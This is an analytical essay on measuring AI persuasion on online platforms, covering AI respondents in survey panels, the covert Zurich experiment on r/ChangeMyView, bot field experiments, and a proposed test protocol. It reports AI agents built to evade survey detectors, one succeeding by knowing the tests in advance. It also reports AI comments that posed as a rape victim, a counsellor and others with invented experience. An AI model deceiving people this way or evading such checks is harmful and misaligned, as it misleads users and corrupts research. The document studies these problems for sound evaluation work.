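An experiment is less vulnerable than a poll to respondents who always favour one side, because randomisation puts them in both groups. But Westwood also found that the program could guess a researcher's hypothesis and give answers that supported it. Suppose 6 percent of a panel are AI respondents and the AI being evaluated moves people by 2 points. If the AI respondents ignore the treatment, the estimate falls only to 1.88 points. If they guess the purpose of the study and report a 20-point change whenever they are in the treatment group, the estimate rises to 3.08 points, more than 50 percent larger than the true effect on people.

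### How common are AI respondents?

Westwood showed that AI can complete a survey undetected, but did not show that it often does. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that passing one survey is much easier than staying undetected in a managed panel, where a company tracks each member's identity, devices and answers over time. They also criticise Westwood for withholding his code. One of them works for the survey company Prolific and another used to advise it, so they have an interest in the reputation of such panels, but their distinction between a single survey and a managed panel is sound.

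Prolific also funded *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026), which tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, 11 to 16 percent of respondents appeared to be automated, compared with 1 percent or less on every other platform. The detected responses looked more like scripted bots than language models. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), Prolific's detector had correctly classified 125 surveys completed by AI and 124 completed by people. Westwood objected that outsiders can't check the detector because Prolific hasn't released it. Even with no errors on 124 people, its false alarm rate could be as high as about 2.4 percent. Success against ordinary chatbots also doesn't show that the detector would catch an AI built to evade it.

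Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* because they tried their tests on 211 people in person. Their five most effective tests included typing patterns and invisible instructions that only software would read. Of the people tested in person, 2.4 percent failed at least one, compared with 6 percent of respondents on Prolific, between 8.6 and 19.6 percent on five other platforms, and 41 percent on Mechanical Turk. The difference between Prolific and the in-person group was not statistically significant. If the tests catch every AI respondent, the Rogan–Gladen correction, which adjusts for humans who fail, puts the share of AI respondents on Prolific at about 3.7 percent. Even that may be too high, since humans online who pasted text or looked up answers could also fail.

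Some of the difference between the two studies probably comes from what they counted and whom they recruited. Prolific's detector looked for automated agents, while Zhang and colleagues' tests could also flag people behaving oddly. The Prolific study recruited participants with high approval ratings.

Zhang and colleagues then asked independent experts to build AI agents that could evade detection. The tests caught all six agents whose designers didn't know what the survey contained. They never caught a seventh, whose designer knew the tests and could practise on the survey. However, that designer did not try to beat one of the five tests. This agent took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for people, and cost $6.23 to run, while participants earned $1.

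Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026) point out in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies* that the main protection against such an agent is its high cost, which may not last. If the cost halved three times, running the agent would be profitable. Cost is a weak deterrent to someone who wants to influence a test of political persuasion rather than earn money from surveys. At $6.23 each, the 52 respondents in Westwood's most demanding poll would cost about $324, although the attacker would also need to get them into the panel and selected for the survey.

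Better detection is possible, but text alone is not enough. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, found that existing text detectors did little better than guessing when AI agents imitated whole respondents. Combining clues from the agents' behaviour raised the average AUC by 0.14 over the best existing detector. Zhang and colleagues recommend changing the tests regularly, because the seventh agent escaped by knowing them in advance. Tchernichovski and Jacoby note that this is difficult for scientists, who are expected to publish their methods so that others can repeat them.

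Identity checks make it harder to create many fake panel members, but they can't establish who wrote an answer. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026) describes a pilot in which 45 percent of participants recruited through Prolific, which advertises ID-checked participants, copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question. Some may have had innocent reasons, but if a verified person in a persuasion experiment asks a chatbot for an opinion, the answer may reflect the chatbot's output instead of the effect of the treatment.

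An evaluator could reduce this risk by interviewing panel members in person or by video, but stricter checks change who takes part. Tchernichovski and Jacoby warn that undocumented workers, political minorities and others with reasons to avoid a registry may refuse biometric identification. If those people respond differently to the evaluated AI, even an all-human panel could give a wrong estimate of its effect on the platform's human users. Weighting the panel to match the users' ages and locations would correct this only if, among people of the same age and location, those who accept the checks respond like those who refuse them.

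## What have experiments on live platforms shown so far?

Only a few experiments have tested whether automated accounts can influence people on a real platform. In the best known, AI arguments succeeded several times as often as human ones, but there was no control group without AI. Two others had a control group, but their bots handed out links or awards instead of arguing, and had little effect.

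### AI arguments on r/ChangeMyView

Users of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit community with almost 4 million members, post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who changes their mind awards a "delta" to the comment that persuaded them. From November 2024 to March 2025, a University of Zurich team posted AI-written comments there without telling anyone. The team's anonymous write-up, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), covers replies to 1,061 posts.

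The team's software assigned each post at random to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, language models received only the post. In the personalised condition, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had predicted from the person's posting history. The "community aligned" condition used a version of GPT-4o trained on earlier comments that had won deltas. For each post, the software drafted 16 replies and a model picked the best one in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the winning reply for harmful content before it was posted.

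| Type of comment | Share that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised AI | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| Generic AI | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| Community-aligned AI | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human | 2.7% | 2–3% |

Only the first three rows come from a randomised comparison. Personalisation made no clear difference, since the gap of 1.2 percentage points has a margin of error of about 8 points if the three groups were equal in size. Surprisingly, training on winning comments seems to have halved the success rate. But the other two conditions used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B as well as GPT-4o, so the models may explain part of the difference.

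The AI figures cover 478 posts, because the team discarded another 583 that somebody later deleted. People may be more likely to delete a post when the discussion goes badly, and the AI's comment was part of that discussion. If none of the discarded posts would have produced a delta, the AI's overall success rate would fall from about 15 percent to 7 percent. That is still more than twice the human rate, so deletions alone probably don't explain the gap.

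### One AI comment among many human ones

The write-up reports that the AI succeeded at three to six times the human rate. Part of that advantage could come from how the team calculated the two rates. The AI left one comment per post, so quiet and busy threads count equally in its average. The human rate pools all top-level comments, so a thread with 95 of them counts 19 times as much as a thread with 5.

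Suppose the AI adds one comment to each of two such threads, and each poster awards one delta to a comment picked at random.

| Thread | Human comments | Expected deltas for humans | AI's chance of a delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 5 | 0.83 | 16.7% |
| Busy | 95 | 0.99 | 1.0% |
| Success rate across both | | 1.8% | 8.9% |

The AI appears nearly five times as persuasive as people, even though the posters ignored what anyone wrote. These thread sizes are invented, and the real bias could be much smaller. Comparing each AI comment with the average human comment in the same thread would remove the bias, but the write-up does not report that comparison.

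The team did address two other objections. The AI usually commented within the first half hour, but the results held after adjusting for timing. And although many human comments are careless, the personalised AI's success rate also ranked in the 98th percentile among experts, defined as active users who had already earned at least 30 deltas. This ranking is the strongest evidence that the AI was unusually good, but it isn't conclusive, because users choose which threads to join, and an expert who prefers busy ones will have a lower success rate.

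Even a fair comparison with human comments would not show how many minds the AI changed, since some of its deltas might otherwise have gone to people. Suppose there are 100 threads with 10 human comments each, and 30 of the posters would award one delta without the AI. If the AI also comments, it wins 17 deltas, but 10 of them come from posters whom a human comment would have persuaded anyway.

| | Without the AI | With the AI |
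|---|---|---|
| Deltas for human comments | 30 | 20 |
| Deltas for AI comments | 0 | 17 |
| Posters who changed their minds | 30 | 37 |
| Success rate of human comments | 3% | 2% |

The AI's success rate is 17 percent, but it changed only 7 additional minds. It also lowered the human success rate, which makes the AI's rate look better by comparison. The Zurich team can't rule out this displacement because it didn't randomly assign any threads to receive no AI comment. It found that the community's overall success rate was not significantly different in the year before the experiment (p = 0.10), but this is weak evidence against displacement because the overall rate also covers threads that the AI never entered.

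The experiment therefore estimates differences between three AI systems on a forum with the usual background exposure. It doesn't estimate any system's added-exposure effect because it has no comparison with threads where the AI didn't post. Its subjects had also asked to hear opposing arguments. A delta records what they said in public that day, and no one checked later whether the change lasted.

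### Were the posters human?

Alpert and Adams (2025) object in *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* that the Zurich team didn't control for bots and may have measured how well language models persuade other language models. The team reported no check that posters or rival commenters were human. Automated posters might award deltas more readily than people do, and automated commenters that rarely win any would lower the success rate attributed to humans.

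Neither problem is likely to explain the whole gap. If people gave deltas to AI and human comments equally often, 2.7 percent of the time, about 15 percent of posters would have to be bots that gave every AI comment a delta to raise the generic AI's rate to 16.8 percent. If a fifth of the "human" comments were automated and never won a delta, the true human rate would be 3.4 percent instead of 2.7. Automated accounts could have exaggerated the AI's advantage, but the missing control group and the pooling of comments are more serious problems.

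The write-up also states that users never raised concerns that AI had written the comments, and treats this as a sign that AI-powered botnets could blend into online communities. But the forum's rules discourage such accusations. When the moderators revealed the experiment in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), they had to explain that the rule against them did not stop members from discussing the fake accounts in that thread. Reddit's own systems caught most of the accounts. According to Alpert and Adams, the company removed 21 of the 34, and the moderators' post lists the other 13 as still active.

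### What the AI comments contained

After the experiment became public, Reddit allowed the moderators to release the AI's comments. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 of them, from 1,515 threads. They used a language model, Llama 3.3, to label each comment for claims about identity, appeals to authority and signs of biased reasoning.

In 43 percent of the comments, the AI claimed a social, professional or personal identity, such as being an immigrant or a lawyer. In 65 percent, it appealed to first-hand experience, which a language model can't have had. It cited outside sources such as laws or research in 75 percent, and disagreed with or corrected the other person in 93 percent. Jaidka and Ahmed did not compare these with human comments from the same threads, but they cite earlier studies that found far fewer appeals to authority in human comments on the forum.

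These invented identities affect what the success rates measure. A story about surviving an assault may persuade because readers believe it happened, and an AI that admitted to being an AI could not use it. A developer who wants to know how well a model argues would therefore learn little from a success rate that combines its arguments with its false testimony. The combined rate is more relevant to a platform worried about covert campaigns, since a dishonest operator would use both.

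Jaidka and Ahmed can't separate the two, because they did not test whether comments with an invented identity won more deltas, and the released comments aren't labeled with the model or condition that produced them. They also describe confirmation bias as especially prevalent, but by their own counts it appeared in 24 percent of comments, less often than four of the other seven biases. They checked the labels for biased reasoning against two human annotators on 400 examples. Agreement was high, but they had also used those examples to revise the instructions, so they regard the accuracy figures as an upper limit.

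### The dispute over consent

The Zurich team told the forum's moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended. The moderators told the community on April 26 and objected that the forum bans undisclosed AI content, that nobody had consented, and that the AI had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. They also complained that the team had switched from the "values based arguments" in its approved plan to personalised ones without consulting the ethics commission again.

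The researchers apologised for breaking the rules but argued that disclosure would have made the experiment unfeasible, that they had reviewed every comment for harm, and that the subject was important enough to justify the breach. The university's ethics commission issued a formal warning to the principal investigator but opposed suppressing the results, saying that the project yielded important insights and the risks were minimal.

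The commission had advised the team beforehand to justify its approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules, according to a university spokesperson quoted in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* (2025). This advice was not binding. 404 Media also published part of the prompt for the model that guessed posters' personal characteristics, which included the false statement that the users had given informed consent.

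The argument that disclosure was unfeasible is stronger for some questions than for others. Participants in the experiment on the Harris–Trump election knew that an AI would try to persuade them, and it still shifted their opinions, so researchers can measure how persuasive an AI's arguments are without deception. It is harder to measure the effect of a covert campaign openly, but the team could have asked the moderators for permission without alerting every member. The moderators say they would have refused, which may explain why the team did not ask but hardly justifies it. *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that one moderator told Retraction Watch the forum is happy to help researchers who approach it first.

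The moderators also pointed to OpenAI, which tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions without involving its users. That avoids the ethical problem, but a saved discussion can't show how a live community reacts. The lack of a control group is a better argument against the team. Without one, the results can't show that the AI changed any minds that people would not have changed, and they would need to show that for their importance to outweigh the lack of consent.

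Critics disagreed with the commission about harm as well. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether members would still trust that they were talking with people. The answer also matters for measurement, since a community that suspects bots may respond differently to the next experiment.

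Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands. The researchers then decided not to publish, apologised, and permanently stopped using their dataset, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* (2025). As a result, nobody outside the team can check how much of the AI's advantage comes from comparing it with pooled human comments.

### Bots with an untreated control group

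An earlier experiment on Twitter had the control group that the Zurich experiment lacked. Askari, Chhabra and colleagues (2024), in *Incentivizing news consumption on social media platforms using large language models*, studied 28,457 American users who tweeted about sport, entertainment or lifestyle. For two weeks in early 2023, 28 bots replied to users in two treatment groups but not to those in the control group. The replies contained a remark generated by GPT-2, a primitive model by current standards, a link to a reliable news outlet and a suggestion to follow it. The bots had women's names and photographs in one treatment group and men's in the other.

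Users who received a reply from a female bot followed 0.75 more news accounts than comparable controls, and those who received one from a male bot followed 0.69 more. Users had followed about 14 on average beforehand. Those who received replies from female bots also liked slightly more news posts. The bots had no significant effect on how often people shared news, posted about politics or liked political posts. The bots posted about 28,000 replies and received 241 answers, fewer than one per hundred.

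The bots replied only to tweets that contained certain keywords, and about 36 percent of the whole sample posted no such tweet during the experiment, so many users assigned to a treatment group never received a reply. If a reply leads a person to follow 0.7 more news accounts and 64 percent of people receive one, the average effect of being in the treatment group is about 0.45 more accounts, which is the figure someone needs when deciding whether to deploy the bots.

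Comparing only the users who received replies with the entire control group would undo the randomisation, because people who tweet about sport every day differ from people who rarely tweet. Askari and colleagues reweighted the groups to match on numbers of followers, accounts followed, tweets and likes, but the groups could still differ in other ways. They had collected the control group's tweets, so they could have compared users who received replies with controls who had used the same keywords.

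Unusually, the researchers tried to exclude automated subjects by dropping accounts that scored above 0.60 on Botometer, a bot detector that rates accounts from 0 to 1. The resulting sample probably contains fewer bots than Twitter as a whole, but calling it "nonbot", as they do, is too confident. They did not estimate spillover. The bots' replies were public, so friends in the control group could have seen them, but the direct effect was so small that any indirect effect was probably tiny.

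Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) ran a more recent test on Reddit, reported in *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*. Between April 2025 and January 2026, they selected 2,442 posts and comments in 12 communities on subjects such as personal finance, books and science. They gave most of the writers a symbolic award worth one dollar, with a short private message. The message came from an account that either looked human or introduced itself as a bot. It praised the writer's logic, empathy or moral integrity, or said the writer had won a lottery. Each of the eight combinations of account and message had 263 to 275 contributions, as did an untreated control group.

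Awards did not make people post more. Compared with the controls, people who won the bot's lottery wrote fewer contributions (p = 0.027) and fewer words (p = 0.009) over the next 12 hours. People praised for moral integrity by an apparent human got more votes on their later contributions (p = 0.048). Recipients were also more likely to send a private message to an apparent human than to a bot, so at least some had noticed who gave them the award.

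The isolated effects on later activity may well be due to chance. Oda and colleagues had planned to correct for the number of comparisons but reported uncorrected p-values after finding so few effects. Nine groups form 36 pairs, and the researchers measured nine aspects of later activity, which makes 324 possible comparisons. If awards had no effect, about 16 of these would be expected to be significant at the 5 percent level, and the researchers report 15. None of the three results above has a p-value below about 0.006, the threshold needed to correct for just the eight comparisons with the control group on a single outcome.

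Oda and colleagues required recipients' accounts to be at least 30 days old and have a modest posting history, but didn't otherwise screen them for bots. Automated recipients would probably ignore an award, which would dilute any effect. The analysis of tone and vocabulary has another weakness, because it includes only the 545 people who wrote at least 50 words both before and after the award. If an award changes how much people write, it also changes who is in that analysis.

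The researchers tracked votes and replies to each recipient's later contributions, which captures some of the influence on other users. They didn't randomise communities, so they couldn't estimate the total effect of giving everyone an award. But roughly 2,200 awards over nine months in very large communities are unlikely to have affected the controls much.

Software ran the "human" accounts too, so the experiment mostly compared labels rather than humans and machines. Like the Twitter experiment, it provides little evidence about persuasion by argument. Oda and colleagues considered having GPT-4 write a public comment to go with each award, but dropped the idea because the comments were generic and repetitive. Their results are compatible with AI conversations having large effects, because a badge and a compliment are a far weaker treatment than a tailored argument.

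### More engagement, less support

*The Influence of the Vocal Few* (Donati and Song, 2026) reports a Facebook experiment that dealt with interference more thoroughly than the others, though it used no AI-written messages. Working with Color of Change, an American racial justice organisation, the researchers first advertised its message to about 135,000 people and collected their comments. In spring 2025, they showed some of the same advertisements to about 1.05 million new users, with two supportive comments, two opposing ones, one of each, or none.

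Any new comment could have spoiled the comparison. If a supporter had replied beneath the opposing comments, later viewers would have seen a mixture of views. The researchers used software that immediately hid each new comment from everyone except its author. They also equalised the number of shares, balanced the number of reactions, and chose delivery settings intended to keep Facebook's algorithm from showing the versions to different kinds of people.

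Until users click to open the comments on a Facebook advertisement, they can see how many there are but not which side they take. As expected, supportive, opposing and mixed comments all raised the share of people who clicked by almost exactly the same amount. If the algorithm had sent the versions to very different audiences, these increases would probably have differed.

Opposing comments raised interactions (reactions, comments and shares) by about 43 percent compared with no comments. The percentage is large because interactions were rare, rising from 0.020 to 0.029 percent of users, or from about 53 to 77 people in a group of 265,000. Clicks on the organisation's link rose by 15 percent, from about 600 to 690. Some estimates were less certain under a stricter significance test, but the differences between opposing and supportive comments remained significant for both interactions and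 clicks.

Most of the additional interactions supported the organisation, perhaps because its sympathisers wanted to answer the critics. To test whether opposing comments changed attitudes, Donati and Song ran a separate survey experiment with 3,868 people on Prolific. The comments moved attitudes away from the organisation by 0.12 standard deviations and lowered the share of people willing to donate part of a possible lottery prize from about 73 percent to 68 percent, a relative fall of 7.2 percent. An evaluator who counted likes might therefore wrongly conclude that opposing comments had won people over to the cause.

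The survey showed everyone the comments, but on Facebook only about 0.3 percent of users clicked to expand the advertisement. If the comments lowered willingness to donate by 5.3 percentage points among those users and had no effect on anyone else, the average across the whole audience would fall by about 0.016 points. Opposing comments might matter more on sites such as Reddit, where people see them without clicking.

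Hiding new comments removes a source of bias but also changes what the experiment measures. It estimates the direct effect of a fixed pair of comments on someone who sees the advertisement. On an ordinary page, those comments would also provoke replies that influence later readers, and the total effect would include that influence. The researchers accept this limitation. Their main checks of the audience cover age, gender and delivery, not whether accounts were automated. The difference was only 24 additional interactions, so a few dozen bots that interacted more with one version could bias the result.

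### A real influence campaign

All four experiments tested material that researchers had chosen or produced. In a 2023 *Nature Communications* paper, the political scientist Gregory Eady and colleagues instead studied the Russian Internet Research Agency's activity on Twitter during the 2016 American election. They surveyed about 1,500 Americans more than once during the election campaign and used Twitter data to work out which Russian posts could have appeared in each person's feed. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the posts and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting.

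The study improves on the field experiments by examining a real foreign campaign and measuring political attitudes, but nobody randomised who saw the posts. Exposure was concentrated among strong Republicans, who were already likely to vote for Donald Trump and so had little room to move in his direction. Comparing changes in opinion over time removes fixed differences between people, but not differences in how their opinions would have changed without the posts.

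The 1 percent of users who saw most of the campaign's posts amount to only about 15 people in the sample. The study therefore provides some evidence about light exposure across many people, but very little about heavy exposure. The campaign also took place long before language models could hold a conversation, so its apparent failure is weak evidence about what AI-run accounts could achieve now.

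### How the studies compare

None of these studies combined an AI that argues its case, an untreated control group, verified human subjects and a measure of belief.

| Study | What the researchers randomised | Control condition | Check that subjects were human | Outcome | Handling of interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Can AI Change Your View?* | Posts, among three AI conditions | None without AI; comparison with human comments | None reported | Deltas | None; AI may have displaced human comments |
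| Askari and colleagues | Twitter users | No bot replies | Botometer score of 0.60 or less | News accounts followed; likes and posts about news and politics | None reported |
| Oda and colleagues | Reddit posts and comments | No award | Account age and activity only | Later posting, language, votes and replies | Tracked responses to recipients' later posts |
| Donati and Song, Facebook | Users within 18 groups of postal areas | Advertisement without comments | Not among the main checks | Clicks and interactions | Hid new comments in real time |
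| Donati and Song, survey | Survey participants | Posts without comments | Attention check and Prolific's records | Attitudes and donations | Participants did not interact |
| Eady and colleagues | Nothing | People with less exposure | Survey panel | Attitudes and voting | None |

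## What would a sound test look like, and who could run it?

The protocol proposed here takes all of its parts from existing work on network experiments, survey panels and social media feeds, but nobody has yet combined them to test an AI's influence on a live platform.

### A protocol for the forum

The evaluator first chooses which effect to estimate. Suppose a forum's owner is deciding whether to admit the AI being evaluated, which would reply to people in public threads about a ballot measure. The owner needs the total effect on people, which compares treating everyone with treating no one, with the other automated accounts present in both cases. A developer comparing two models would instead place one model in some communities and the other model in the rest.

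Next, the evaluator records background exposure from four weeks before the AI's first post until the end of the test. Software logs the posts that appear on each participant's screen, and the evaluator estimates which posts came from automated accounts and which side those posts took. Outsiders can collect such a log without the platform's help. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, had participants install a browser extension that read their feeds on X. Participants viewed 158 posts a day on average, and before the experiment changed anything, about a third of the posts they viewed concerned politics or social issues. The extension worked only on computers, so the researchers told participants to use X only through its website, an instruction that is hard to enforce.

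With this log, the evaluator can match communities that had similar exposure before the test and see whether other accounts behave differently once the AI arrives. The log can also show whether the AI has less effect on people who have seen many automated arguments. But that comparison isn't randomised, and those people probably already followed politics more closely.

The evaluator then uses records of who replies to whom to group people into communities, and merges communities that share many active members. Within sets of similar communities, the evaluator randomly assigns each community a treated share. In the simplest version, half of the communities have a share of zero, and in the other half, everyone who has agreed to see the AI's posts sees them. A platform that also wants to know how influence spreads can add communities with intermediate shares.

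Before this draw, the evaluator recruits a panel of verified people in each community. If recruitment came later, the AI's presence could affect who joined. Panel members answer surveys on a separate website, which keeps the forum's automated accounts out of the results. The questions cover several subjects, so it is harder to guess that the test is about the ballot measure. Panel members answer before the test, after four weeks with the AI, and again three months later.

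Before the AI posts anything, the evaluator publishes an analysis plan that specifies one main outcome, one date for measuring it, and how to handle people who drop out. The evaluator also commits to comparing communities by their random assignment, keeping treated communities in the analysis even if hardly anyone there replied to the AI. Dropping them would leave only the livelier communities in the treated group.

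A fixed end date matters because repeated checking produces false alarms. Suppose an evaluator checks the results five times at equal intervals and stops as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05. If the AI has no effect, the evaluator still has about a 14 percent chance of reporting an effect. The plan should allow an early stop only for reasons such as harassment, false claims by the AI or a surge of people leaving the study.

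### How many communities the test needs

Suppose the panel has 100 people in each of 200 communities, split evenly between treatment and control. Support scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, and 2 percent of their variation lies between communities (an intracluster correlation of 0.02). The design effect, which accounts for the similarity of people in the same community, is 1 + 99 × 0.02 = 2.98. Then

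smallest detectable effect = 2.8 × √(2 × 25² × 2.98 / 10,000) ≈ 1.7 points.

The 10,000 is the number of panel members in each half, and the 2.8 corresponds to an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect at the 5 percent significance level. The forum as described so far is too small for this test, because its 7,000 people would fill only 70 communities, raising the smallest detectable effect to 2.9 points.

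A test that can detect an effect of 1.7 points is sensitive enough for many purposes, but not for a platform where people have already heard the AI's arguments. In the earlier example of diminishing returns, the AI added only 0.75 points for people who had seen two automated messages. Detecting that would take about 1,040 communities and 104,000 panel members. Recruiting more people in the same 200 communities would not be enough, because the smallest detectable effect can't fall below 1.4 points however many people join.

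The table shows what additional arms (groups of communities, each with its own treated share) would cost.

| Arms | Communities per arm, out of 200 | Smallest detectable effect between two arms | Communities needed to detect 0.75 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (none, all) | 100 | 1.7 points | 1,040 |
| 3 (none, half, all) | about 67 | 2.1 points | 1,560 |
| 4 (none, one-fifth, four-fifths, all) | 50 | 2.4 points | 2,080 |

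Correcting for multiple comparisons would raise these figures further. A platform that only needs to decide whether to admit the AI should therefore use two arms.

The assumed standard deviation is a little cautious. Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, found standard deviations of 20 to 23 points for hostility toward the other party. Adjusting for each person's answers from before the test can reduce the unexplained variation much further. The confidence intervals that Piccardi and colleagues report for a 100-point scale imply a standard deviation of only about 13.5 points, presumably because their analysis adjusted for earlier answers. With that figure, a test with about 300 communities could detect an effect of 0.75 points. But if 5 percent of the variation lay between communities instead of 2 percent,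 the original design could detect only effects of 2.4 points or more.

Money is another limit. Piccardi and colleagues paid each person $20 for a ten-day study. At that rate, 20,000 panel members would cost $400,000 and 104,000 would cost about $2.1 million, before any identity checks. Some people would also drop out. In the X experiment, 69 percent of the participants from one survey company and 90 percent from another finished the study. At those rates, the evaluator would have to enrol between 22,000 and 29,000 people to end with 20,000, and a study that lasts months would probably lose more.

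### Measuring beliefs and actions

A support score measures what people think, but the result of the ballot depends on who votes. An AI could affect one without affecting the other. Suppose a ballot measure has equal numbers of supporters and opponents, and 60 percent of each group votes. If the AI changes no one's opinion but raises turnout among supporters to 63 percent, the measure wins 51.2 percent of the vote. A test that measured only opinion would report no effect.

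Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, examined whether AI's effects on attitudes and actions are related. They recruited 14,779 UK adults, most of whom talked with an AI that urged them to sign one of eight real petitions about subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the person entered their name and email address on a separate website. Compared with a chat on a neutral topic, the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the second experiment, it raised support for the petitions by only 0.15 standard deviations.

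The versions of the AI that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second, and neither differed significantly from zero. Giving people information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for getting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that combined all the others. The AI changed attitudes mainly among people who had not supported the cause, and increased signing mainly among those who already did.

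The correlations are weaker evidence than they look. With 15 conditions, a correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true value from about −0.5 to 0.5, and errors in measuring each condition's effect push the estimate toward zero. The strategies also differed little in how many signatures they produced, so there was little variation to explain. The low rank of the information strategy and the difference between supporters and non-supporters are better reasons to measure both kinds of outcome.

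For the forum, the main outcome should match the owner's question, so it should be the support score if the owner cares about opinion. The evaluator could also offer panel members a real petition or a chance to donate, and check turnout where voting records are public. These records show whether a person voted, but not how.

Turnout is much harder to study with a panel. If 60 percent of people vote and the other assumptions stay the same, the smallest change the test with 200 communities can detect is about 3.4 percentage points. The 340,000 additional votes in the Facebook experiment equal about 0.6 percent of its 61 million users, and detecting an effect of that size would take more than 7,000 communities. Signing a petition right after an AI asks is also much easier than voting weeks later, so the large effects on petitions may not carry over to turnout.

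### Hiding automated posts instead of adding new ones

An evaluator can also study automated persuasion by removing some of it. Software hides posts by suspected automated accounts from a randomly chosen group of people who have agreed to this, and the evaluator compares their opinions with those of people who see the usual feed. The test exposes no one to new persuasion. It estimates the effect of removing the posts, so it can inform a decision about a ban but can't show what effect a new AI would have.

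When people have already seen many automated messages, the effect of hiding those messages can also be easier to detect than the effect of adding another. In the example of diminishing returns, removing the two background messages eventually has six times the effect of adding a third, so a study needs only one thirty-sixth as many people to detect it.

Piccardi and colleagues' experiment on X, published in *Science* in 2025, shows how to run such a test without the platform's cooperation. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans completed a ten-day study using a browser extension. A language model scored each political post for eight kinds of content, including hostility toward the other party and support for political violence, and the extension treated a post as polarising if it contained at least four. Feeds were unchanged for the first three days. The extension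 then moved polarising posts far down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others, while the control groups kept their usual feeds.

Moving the posts down reduced exposure to them by 91 percent. After a week, participants felt 2.1 points warmer toward the other party on a 100-point scale than their control group did. Among people who saw 23 percent more of these posts, warmth fell by 2.5 points. About 74 percent of participants said they noticed no effect on their experience of X, which makes it less likely that they were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

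The exact size of these effects is uncertain. From a pilot with 70 people, the researchers calculated a 95 percent chance of detecting a 2-point change. The confidence intervals from the finished experiment imply that the chance was only about 50 percent for participants who saw fewer polarising posts and 40 percent for those who saw more. Statistically significant results from tests with so little power tend to be overestimates. However, the two changes went in opposite directions, as expected, and short surveys inside the feed gave similar results. An evaluator on the forum should use a larger pilot, or recalculate the standard deviation during the test without comparing the groups, and recruit more people if necessary.

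To adapt the method, the evaluator would replace the search for polarising content with a bot detector. The detector from the earlier examples has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9. On the forum, automated accounts receive 60 percent of the views of posts that argue about the measure. If the detector's rates also apply to views, 92 percent of the views that the software removes would be of automated posts. If automated accounts received only 5 percent of the views, that share would fall to 30 percent, and the experiment would mostly measure the effect of hiding people's posts. A third group, for which the software hides the same number of political posts written by accounts that are probably human, can help separate this effect from the effect of hiding automated posts.

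Hiding automated posts from individuals scattered across a platform misses part of the removal effect. Their friends still see the posts and repeat the arguments, and human authors who left because of the bots don't come back. Suppose 2.5 points of the forum's 4-point removal effect come from posts people read themselves and 1.5 points come through friends. A test on scattered individuals would measure only 2.5 points. If the evaluator instead hides the posts from everyone in randomly chosen communities, and 80 percent of people's contacts belong to their own community, the test would measure 2.5 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 3.7 points.

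Short tests can also underestimate the influence of automated accounts, because hiding today's posts doesn't undo what people came to believe last month. If persuasion fades by 3 percent a day, only 19 percent of the earlier influence is gone after a week and 60 percent after 30 days. If hiding the posts would eventually have an effect of 4 points, the effect would be about 0.8 points after a week and 2.4 after 30 days. A ten-day study like the one on X could therefore find almost nothing even if automated accounts had shifted opinion substantially.

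### Consent and disclosure

Consent is harder to obtain when a test measures influence that spreads, because the test affects people who never joined it. If the forum shows the AI's posts only to people who have agreed to see them, the consent rate limits the share of people who can be treated. The table uses the earlier values of 2 points for the direct effect, 1.5 points for spillover, and 80 percent for the share of contacts in the same community.

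| Share of people who consent | Estimate among panel members (total effect = 3.5 points) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 3.2 |
| 80% | 3.0 |
| 10% | 2.1 |

If only 10 percent of members consent, the evaluator learns little more than the direct effect. To learn more, the evaluator can recruit whole communities in which most active members agree, although such communities may be unusually trusting. Alternatively, moderators can consent on a community's behalf, announce the test and let people opt out. More people would then see the AI, but some would not have read the announcement. An ethics committee might accept this for a labelled AI that makes accurate arguments, but would have less reason to accept it for a covert AI that invents personal stories, as the one in the Zurich experiment did.

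Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026), in *Open Platform Field Experiments*, describe a stricter way to protect bystanders. In their plan to test misinformation labels on the social network Bluesky, participants use a modified app. When they repost misinformation, the app makes it look shared without sharing it, and nobody outside the study can see their new posts. This would suit a test of the direct effect, but because participants can't pass anything on to people who haven't consented, an evaluator who wanted to measure spillover to ordinary users would have to give up that protection.

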